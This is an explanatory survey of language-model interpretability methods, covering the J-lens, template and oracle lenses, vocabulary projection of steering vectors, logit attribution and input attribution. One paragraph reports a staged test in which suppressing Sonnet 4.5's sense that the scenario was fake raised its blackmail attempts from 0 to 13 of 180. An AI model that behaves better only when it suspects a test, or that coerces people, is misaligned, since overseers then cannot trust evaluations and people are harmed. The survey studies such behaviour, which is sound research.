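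A single swap can also change several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. In the full results, which cover countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for "two" or "three".

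### J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with enough J-lens vectors one can usually build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that one can build from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the J-space vector nearest to it. On average, this component accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

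The central experiment tested whether the small J-space component matters more than the rest. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept without the J-lens, taking the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of these vectors, built from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance. The researchers then swapped the model's choice for another item using the J-space component, the remainder or the plain J-lens vectors.

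They ran a similar test on two-step questions, with vectors for the unspoken intermediate step.

| Part swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works indirectly, with later layers detecting the new concept from it and writing that concept back into J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

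Two features of the design make the first column look stronger than it is. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the comparison measures each direction's effect per unit of length. In a real concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component. Second, the J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that raise their own token's score most on average, and the first test measured whether that token came out. The two-step questions are a better test because the output is a different word from the one swapped. On those questions, the remainder had a real effect, and the case for J-space depends more on the last row.

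Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that many brain processes can read, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Part of their evidence comes from the model's weights. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. In some of those layers, however, the MLP blocks amplified certain directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to break activations into a few recurring features) even more. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model actually uses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also distinguishes J-space from the "actual cognitive space" that it might approximate.

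### Computation that bypasses J-space

Sonnet 4.5 can use a fact without routing it through J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French" in J-space, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for all three tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was relying on it.

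In other cases the readouts contained nothing relevant. The model can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readouts while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and a swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero at the heaviest setting, and translation and summarisation became much worse. The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they have no way to predict which group a new task will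 fall into. They suggest that independence from J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic", which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space true by definition.

The lens can detect concepts that affect whether a model behaves badly. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for these and similar words cut the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3% and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might leave no trace in J-space if training had reinforced it until it became automatic.

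### Concepts without a token

The J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates, but it still returns single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. The readout also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model working out how many legs a spider has or from one counting eight spiders.

To name longer concepts, Gurnee and colleagues built what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get a vector $\mu_w$, and turned it into a template:

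$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Subtracting $\mu$, the average over all passages, leaves what is distinctive about the word. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot regardless of the word. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Under idealised assumptions, the result approximates the average slope of the word's probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures for a single token.

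On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed only "phot", while the template lens ranked the whole word near the top. On a set of 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens's success fell sharply as the concepts got longer, but the template lens's stayed roughly constant. Using templates to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven also changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The template method could presumably produce a single vector for "black hole" too.

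Templates partly bring back the tuned lens's main fault. Because they come from passages where the word is about to appear, their readouts sometimes give the answer too early. A few words also turn up on many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the researchers simply filter them out. Someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand, and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model.

A second extension, the oracle lens, trains one model to propose phrases and another to convert each phrase into a template-like vector. Training rewards sets of phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the activation. In a prompt where the user had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens returned "this dosage be toxic and" before the assistant began to reply. Such a phrase is closer to a thought than a list of words is, but the lens's phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in activations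 on average, after rescaling. Methods that describe activations in free text, such as natural language autoencoders, reconstruct more of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that those descriptions also contain more invented content, because both parts of such methods learn together.

### Noise in the average

J-lens readouts are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the average slope poorly approximates the effect of so many remaining layers.

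One experiment suggests that something in the model does change at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and measured which country each activation was closer to. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the change isn't an artefact of the lens. It shows where the model settles on an interpretation, but not whether the earlier layers contain anything readable.

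*R-Lens* suggests that at least some of the noise comes from the J-lens itself. It keeps the J-lens's design but calculates the slopes using layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for tracing an output backwards through a network. Here, these rules limit the build-up of errors, which makes the readouts in early layers clearer and reveals some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

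The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, uses the same kind of backward pass and also changes the average. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each one, and combines the eight matrices:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

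The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ are fitted using questions with a known intermediate step. For example, answering "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" involves identifying the heart. Clusters that give incoherent readouts receive small or negative weights. The finished lens is still one matrix per layer, but unlike the original J-lens, it requires labelled examples. Because it is fitted to recover known intermediate steps, it should do well on tests of that ability, so a fair comparison has to include other kinds of tasks.

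*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* attributes the noise to a different source. It finds that most of the Jacobian's energy (roughly, the size of its entries) comes from effects on the same position or links to a few particular positions, and it proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs of positions. This may give cleaner lists, but it could also discard weak effects on distant positions. The original average was meant to capture a disposition to say a word at some later point, and those weak effects are part of that disposition.

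Averaging also favours certain kinds of representation. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, a mathematical study by Ostrow and colleagues found that the J-lens preferentially picks out "coherent features", directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. If a direction raised the score of "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, its average effect would be zero, even if the model relied on it heavily.

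### Tests on other models

According to Ferreira da Silva, researchers have replicated many of the key results in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Ni and Zou's *Silent Dissent* (2026) is a more demanding comparison because they fixed their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. They asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Three scripted "agents" then insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether the original intermediate step, Spain, was still among the top 100 tokens in the chosen layers. They then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated entity appeared there.

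With the J-lens, the result was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B. With the logit lens, it was never above 0.06. For Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens result was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer.

The J-lens's advantage depends partly on the cutoff. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without requiring a place in the top 100, the logit lens separated Spain from the unrelated entity about as well as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly better in Gemma. Both lenses recovered the information, but a person reading the top of the list would have found it only with the J-lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had also chosen layers where the J-lens did better on separate development questions. They had not done so for Gemma, so the Gemma comparison is the fairest.

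They then added the J-lens direction for the original intermediate step back into the models. This restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the concept was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen. The better readout therefore did not show whether a model would use the concept.

*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens in all eleven layers tested. With the J-lens, the correct answer ranked 11,184th in the first of these layers and reached single digits only in the last. This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it appears, because the test seems to have measured how early the final answer ranks highly, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at anticipating the output. The post also reports that both lenses favor common words, because GPT-2's output step adds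 a fixed amount to each token's score whatever the activation contains, and this amount correlates with how common the token is (a correlation of 0.66).

### Does a readout have a right answer?

For the same layer, the logit lens may return a word fragment, while the J-lens returns "Mars" and the tuned lens returns "red". At the final layer, the model's own output shows which readout is correct. Middle layers have no such standard, and each lens uses its own, which depends on the training target for the tuned lens and on the texts used for averaging for the J-lens.

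The geometric lens is an attempt to find a standard for a vector's meaning inside the model itself. It starts from networks with piecewise linear units, such as units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible vectors into regions and applies a single linear function within each. If a middle-layer vector received no more information from other positions, the remaining layers would carry it to one particular token, which the geometric lens treats as the vector's true meaning. Running the remaining layers with attention to other positions switched off reveals this token, without training or a collection of texts.

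This gives every vector a definite reading, but that reading is only what the model would output if the vector's position stopped receiving information from the others. Suppose the later MLPs turn "Mars" into "red" without using information from other positions. The geometric lens would return "red" and miss the intermediate step "Mars", as the tuned lens does. The argument also ignores normalisation, which real models apply at every layer and which is not piecewise linear.

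A vector that later layers use in several ways may have no single correct label. Swapping one direction for another avoids this problem because it tests a prediction about behaviour. If the model uses a direction to represent "spider", replacing it with the direction for "ant" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six, and should also change its answers to other questions about the animal.

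## Projecting weights, features and steering directions onto the vocabulary

The lenses described so far translate activations, which a model computes for each prompt. But $W_U$ can multiply any vector with the right number of entries, including directions stored in the model's weights and steering vectors that researchers build. This is a quick way to label a model's parts with words, but the label shows only a vector's direct effect on the word scores. Much of its effect may come from how later layers respond to it.

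### Neurons and features

An MLP block, also called a feed-forward block, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream when it responds. The block's output is the sum

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

where $s_j$ is the strength of neuron $j$'s response and $v_j$ is its value vector. Zhang and colleagues trace this picture of the block as a memory to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, who also projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues extended the projection to attention weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023).

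If a value vector's top tokens were "gravity", "orbit" and "planet", one would label its neuron "astronomy". Value vectors are the same for every prompt, so one can label every neuron without running the model. In many recent designs, however, $s_j$ can be negative, and the neuron then suppresses the words in its label.

$W_U$ can also project the output directions of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in activations. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B that promote or suppress tokens with the same initial letter. Layer 25 is the model's last layer, where projection is most reliable. The projected tokens show what a feature does to the output, which may differ from what activates it. For example, a feature that responds to French cities might promote the word "France" or a comma.

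### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the model contributed to one word's score on one prompt. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added, so its product with a row of $W_U$ splits into the same terms:

$$z_w = \sum_i \frac{u_w \cdot c_i}{r}$$

Here $c_i$ is what part $i$ added, where a part can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. The normalisation divides the final vector by $r$, the root mean square of its entries. It also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which we can absorb into $u_w$.

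Suppose the stream has two numbers and the row for "event" is (5, 0). Three parts add up to (7, 1), so $r = \sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$:

| Part | Adds to the stream | Contribution to the logit of "event" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attention head | (4, 2) | 4 |
| MLP | (2, −1) | 2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 7 |

Without the MLP, the logit would be 6.6, not 5 as this seems to imply, because removing the MLP leaves (5, 2) and lowers $r$ to about 3.8. A neuron that adds (0, 16) contributes exactly zero by this method, yet it raises $r$ to 13 and cuts the logit from 7 to 2.7. Every other logit shrinks in the same proportion, so the model becomes less certain but the ranking of words stays the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons like this in GPT-2. They write almost entirely into directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero, and change the length of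 the final vector.

Holding $r$ at its original value makes the contributions add up exactly. They then show how the score divides among the parts, but not what would happen if one part were missing. It also helps to compare the logits of two words, such as "event" and "surface", because a part that adds 3 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Like the lenses, the method attributes little to an attention head whose output matters only through a later MLP.

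### Function vectors

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, April 2026) tested whether such vectors work only where the logit lens can find the answer. The study ran 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

To build a vector, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last position of 15 prompts that each contained five worked examples, and subtracted the average for the same questions without examples. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples should make the model behave as if it had seen them. Nadaf did this for eight wordings of each task, and searched for the layer and strength that worked best. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to runs without the examples or the vector, and counted a success if the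 correct answer was among the top ten tokens.

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the answer was readable but steering failed. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both measures, the 72 pairs of task and model came out as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

The gap between steering and the lens was largest for naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama, where steering reached 96% and the lens 4.7%. For capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%.

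The vectors were also unreadable. Even those that steered with over 90% accuracy projected to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". In every model, at most 3.5% of the top fifty tokens were correct answers, averaged over tasks. The first-letter vectors were a partial exception because they projected mostly to single characters, although these were not the correct letters.

A function vector is unlikely to point at a particular answer, because the same vector has to turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo". Nadaf concludes that it acts more like an instruction to later layers. The Paris and Rome model shows how this could work. Suppose its unread third coordinate determines whether later layers rotate the other two. A steering vector of (0, 0, 5) would then change the output from Rome to Paris, even though it projects to equal scores for all three tokens.

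The timing fits this explanation. In the four tasks that Nadaf plots as representative, steering worked best at layers 2–8, while readable answers appeared only at layers 28–32. The median gap was smaller, at 12 layers, across all pairs where Nadaf could measure both.

### How much the function-vector study establishes

A change of coordinates could also explain why the lens missed the answers. Nadaf tested this with a diagonal tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps. (Nadaf counts 10 gaps elsewhere in the study and doesn't explain the difference.) A diagonal lens can rescale each coordinate and add a constant, but it can't mix coordinates, so it couldn't have corrected the quarter turn in the Paris and Rome model. A full tuned lens might have done better, as might the J-lens, which came out three months later.

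A small neural network trained to read the answer from the activations closed five of the ten gaps. At layer 2 of the base Llama, it put the correct capital in its top ten for 40% of countries it had not seen in training, compared with 12.5% for a control network trained on shuffled answers. So the activations contained some of the missing information, in a form that $W_U$ could not decode. Three of the five remaining gaps involved the colours of objects. On these, the control did better than the real network because the task has only about eight colours and a top-ten list can hold them all, so this test can't show whether the activations contained the colour.

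The headline gaps have other problems. Without the vector, the base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was little for the logit lens to detect. Nadaf repeated the measurement with the vector added, and the capital still appeared in the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. That is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy, because at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output step. The mismatch may arise because the steering score accepted the capital anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens was applied only to the first. The first-letter score was even more lenient. It accepted any output of up to three tokens that contained the letter, so a model that just repeated the word would have passed.

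The contrast between 3 and 10 also depends on how steering is scored. Nadaf defines successful steering by the average over the eight wordings, but the published counts match the results for the best wording of each task. Using the study's averages, 8 pairs are readable but not steerable and 9 are steerable but not readable. Three of those 8 come from a sentiment task where the lens only had to choose between two options, so guessing would have cleared the 10% threshold. Excluding them leaves 5, so the case Nadaf expected is still more common than the table suggests.

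The unreadable projections are the firmer result because they don't depend on this scoring. They show that a direction can have a large effect on later computation even when its projection doesn't give a readable word. Other tools may still detect the effect, and in at least one model the logit lens can too. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the object-colour vector raised the lens's success from 1% to 92%.

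### Readable and unreadable steering vectors

There seems to be no direct replication, but studies of other steering vectors have had similar results. *Weight Patching* (2026) projected vectors for following instructions in three Llama models and found mostly diffuse lists of tokens. There were a few exceptions, such as the vector for avoiding commas, which gave punctuation. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) trained a vector to help detect machine-written text and found that the vector's projection poorly predicted which logits the vector would change.

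Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest support in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains that models make from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics. One fixed vector per layer, across a range of layers, recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. They then trained vectors at single layers and projected them onto the vocabulary. Vectors from layers 2 to 20 steered well, even though their readouts were about as spread out as those of random directions and consisted mainly of word fragments and symbols. Vectors from about layer 26 onward steered worse, but their top tokens increasingly included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which make sense for a model that has learned to check its work.

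Cai and colleagues suggest that an early vector can have different effects in different contexts because many later layers process it. A late vector pushes towards "Wait" at every position, even when there is nothing to reconsider. When they let the strength of the late vectors vary with the activation, performance improved, which fits this explanation.

But vectors from late layers can be both readable and useful. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often gave the correct final answer without mentioning the error. They then averaged the difference in activations between these runs and normal ones. In late layers, the resulting vector projected to "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B, and to "Wait" and "however" in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.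 Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that a steering vector, taken from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, projected to words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for the study's other tasks did not appear readable. So a readable projection is a useful clue about a steering vector, but an unreadable one is no reason to think the vector does nothing.

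### Directions the output layer scarcely reads

Singular value decomposition sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly $W_U$ amplifies them:

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$$

Moving one unit along direction $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change, and $a_i$ is its pattern across the vocabulary.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, listed the top tokens for the 30 most amplified directions in three models. The most coherent group was punctuation and common function words in GPT-OSS-120B, Korean characters in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and English words printed with the old long *s* in Gemma-2-2B. Miyashita treats such groups as clues to the training data, which for Gemma would include many digitised old books.

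Some directions have almost no effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop close to zero at around the 755th. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark" and finds attention heads and MLP components whose weights let them communicate through these directions. Such messages would barely affect a logit-lens readout.

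*HARP* (2025) defines the "reasoning subspace" as the directions that $W_U$ filters out, and uses them to detect false statements by models. The fact that $W_U$ filters out a direction doesn't show that the model reasons with it.

The weakest directions of the unembedding also matter for predicting the next word. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) replaced the final vector's component in the weakest 5% of directions with an average from other texts, in ten models. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the model's probabilities and damaged its predictions several times as much. The damage was concentrated in a minority of texts.

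The explanation is that most of the vocabulary has almost no chance of coming next. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" equal probability after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes only two of 100,000 logits, but it shifts the odds between the two words from 50:50 to 73:27. Xu found that the difference between the two leading candidates' rows in $W_U$ lies disproportionately in the weakest directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the directions that *HARP* assigns to reasoning changed the top token more often than random removals of the same length. A component that writes into these weak directions could have a nearly flat readout and still decide between "cup" and "glass".

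## Attributing an output to input tokens

Attribution scores parts of the input by their contribution to an output. It doesn't require reading internal vectors as words, so it still counts influence that travels through directions that barely show up when read through the vocabulary. Before calculating anything, a researcher has to choose three things: the *units* (the parts of the input that receive scores), the *baseline* (what the model receives in place of an absent part) and the *target* (the single output number that the scores explain).

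For text, the simplest choice is to use tokens as the units, a padding token that stands for nothing as the baseline, and the score of one output word as the target. These choices affect the result. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), the median agreement between different models' attributions was 0.451 when the units were sentences, but only 0.168 when they were single words. For an answer of several tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole sequence as the target. This gives one number for the entire reply, but a prompt word can then score highly because it affected the reply's tone rather than its content.

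### Four ways to score two words

Take the review "A superb, moving film" and a classifier that outputs one number for how positive a text is. Suppose that only two words matter, that "superb" is worth 3 and "moving" 1, and that the output can't exceed 3. If $s$ and $m$ run from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual word), the classifier computes

$$F(s, m) = \min(3,\; 3s + m)$$

*Erasure* removes one word at a time and measures how much the output drops. Removing "superb" lowers the output from 3 to 1, so "superb" gets a score of 2. Removing "moving" leaves the output at 3, so "moving" gets a score of 0, although on its own it would have raised the output from 0 to 1.

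*Gradient times input* multiplies each input number by the slope of the output with respect to that number. It needs only one backward pass, but in this example the output has already reached its ceiling, so both slopes are zero and neither word gets any credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic fault of gradients.

A token's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, is the average of what it contributes when the tokens are added in every possible order. "Superb" adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. "Moving" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Twenty tokens have more than two quintillion possible orders, so in practice researchers have to sample them.

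*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, fades in the whole input from the baseline and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is how far the fade has gone. In the example, the output reaches its ceiling at $\alpha = 0.75$. Until then the slope is 3 for "superb" and 1 for "moving", so their scores are 2.25 and 0.75. In a real model each word is a vector, and the word's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

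| Method | "superb" | "moving" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

The last two rows obey a rule called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline, here 3 − 0, but this doesn't determine how to divide that difference among the inputs. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the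 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, although only integrated gradients satisfies certain other lists of properties.

The practical case for integrated gradients is mixed. It needs 20 to 300 evaluations of the model, far fewer than Shapley values need for a long input. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to build steering vectors, found it the most reliable of several gradient methods for both text and vision-language models. But in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), which scored how much written reasoning steps influence one another, plain gradients did almost as well with much less computation.

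### Deletion tests

To find out which scores reflect what a model relies on, researchers usually delete the highest-scoring units first and measure how quickly the target falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline, restores the same units first and measures how quickly the target recovers.

These tests commonly use only the ranking. Erasure, Shapley values and integrated gradients all put "superb" first, so they would get the same mark despite their different scores. Rankings also change easily when many scores are close together. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives this as the reason for its own method's weaker insertion results, since a little noise was enough to reorder the words.

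A more basic problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output might drop for this reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore deletes only 10–30% of an image, to keep large masks and unnatural replacements from dominating the result. A deletion test must also replace the deleted input with some baseline, which favours any attribution method that uses the same baseline.

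### Vectors between words

Halfway along the path of integrated gradients, the model receives the embedding of "superb" multiplied by one half. This vector may be far from every row of the embedding matrix. The model never saw such vectors in training, so we may learn little from its gradients there about how it treats real words.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight path with one that stays close to the vocabulary. From the current word, their method picks a neighbouring word as an anchor, adjusts any entries of its vector that would move away from the baseline, and repeats the process from there. They tested three small models from the BERT family on three sets of film reviews, and the new method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In one case, masking the fifth of words ranked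 most important lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 0.95 with the straight path and by up to 1.26 with the new one. A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), spaces points evenly along the straight line before looking for nearby words.

The improvement depended on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren had used the padding token. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that this token's vector is untrained and could happen to lie near a real word. If it lay halfway to both words in the example, the baseline would already score 2, leaving integrated gradients only 1 point to divide. Enguehard instead used BERT's "mask" token, which the model learned in training to treat as a missing word. In the case above, the drop rose to 1.96 for the straight path and 1.69 for the discretised one. Gradient times input, which uses no baseline,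 scored almost the same in both studies (0.40 and 0.41), so the comparison seems fair. With "mask" as the baseline, the straight path beat the discretised one on this measure in all nine combinations, so choosing a sensible baseline mattered more than staying near real words.

Enguehard also objected that fading every word at once can change the meaning of the sentence. Sequential integrated gradients fades one word at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. It did best in most of the tests, with a drop of 2.02 in the same case. But the scores no longer sum to the difference in output between the whole input and an all-mask baseline, and the computation required grows with the number of words. By Enguehard's sum rule, each word's total, before a final rescaling, equals the change in output when that word alone becomes "mask". This is erasure, which needs no gradients. It would again give "moving"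 a score of zero. Its good results are also less surprising because the tests themselves mask words.

### Sound has no ready-made units

Thirty seconds of speech, cut into 10-millisecond frames with 80 frequency bands each, gives 3,000 × 80 = 240,000 cells. No cell is a word, and removing one changes almost nothing. An audio language model receives fewer vectors than this, but they don't correspond to words either. According to *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), a minute of speech becomes 750 to 1,500 vectors, so each covers 40 to 80 milliseconds.

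Sound has no "mask" token to use as a baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so any part of the input equal to the baseline gets zero attribution. If the baseline is silence, a pause gets none, even if it made the model write a full stop. A noise baseline can give the pause some attribution, but the model may process the noise as rain. Images have the same problem. A black baseline gives zero attribution to a cat's black fur. A blurred baseline keeps the cat's colour and rough shape, so only the detail removed by blurring gets attribution.

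One solution is to borrow units from a transcript. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) scores the stretch of audio for each word, and treats pitch, speaking rate and background noise separately. Since nobody can delete the pitch of a voice, the method changes it in controlled steps and subtracts the average result from the original:

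$$r(p) = f(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(\tilde{x}_j)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are the altered recordings. Each score is easy to understand, but the method can detect that pitch matters only if someone thinks to test it.

*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) attributes the outputs of models that transcribe or translate speech to patches of the spectrogram. It uses an image-processing algorithm to group neighbouring cells of similar energy into patches, then masks random combinations of patches 20,000 times. Masked cells are set to the recording's mean energy, as they were in the models' training. The effect of masking is measured by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after, which covers the whole vocabulary rather than only the chosen token.

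In the transcription test, a higher score means that errors rose faster as the top-ranked cells were removed. SPES scored 92.5, compared with 71.4 for masking individual cells and 65.0 for a method that hides sound behind white noise. The test removes cells by setting them to the mean, as SPES does, so the comparison with white noise is not quite fair. Replacing the patches with a regular grid lowered the score only to 90.7, while using the chosen token's probability as the target lowered it to 87.4. The maps also made phonetic sense, highlighting frequencies above 4,000 Hz for "so", where the *s* is strong, and a band near 300 Hz for "no", typical of an *n*.

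*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza et al., 2026) combines attribution with vocabulary projection for audio language models that write captions. To locate a beep in time, the method applies $W_U$ to the final-layer vector at each audio position and reads off the score for "beep". To locate it in frequency, the method removes one of ten frequency bands at a time and measures the drop in the word's probability. Multiplying the time and frequency profiles gives a map over both. The map cannot show a siren's rising pitch, because the multiplication assumes the same frequency profile at every moment.

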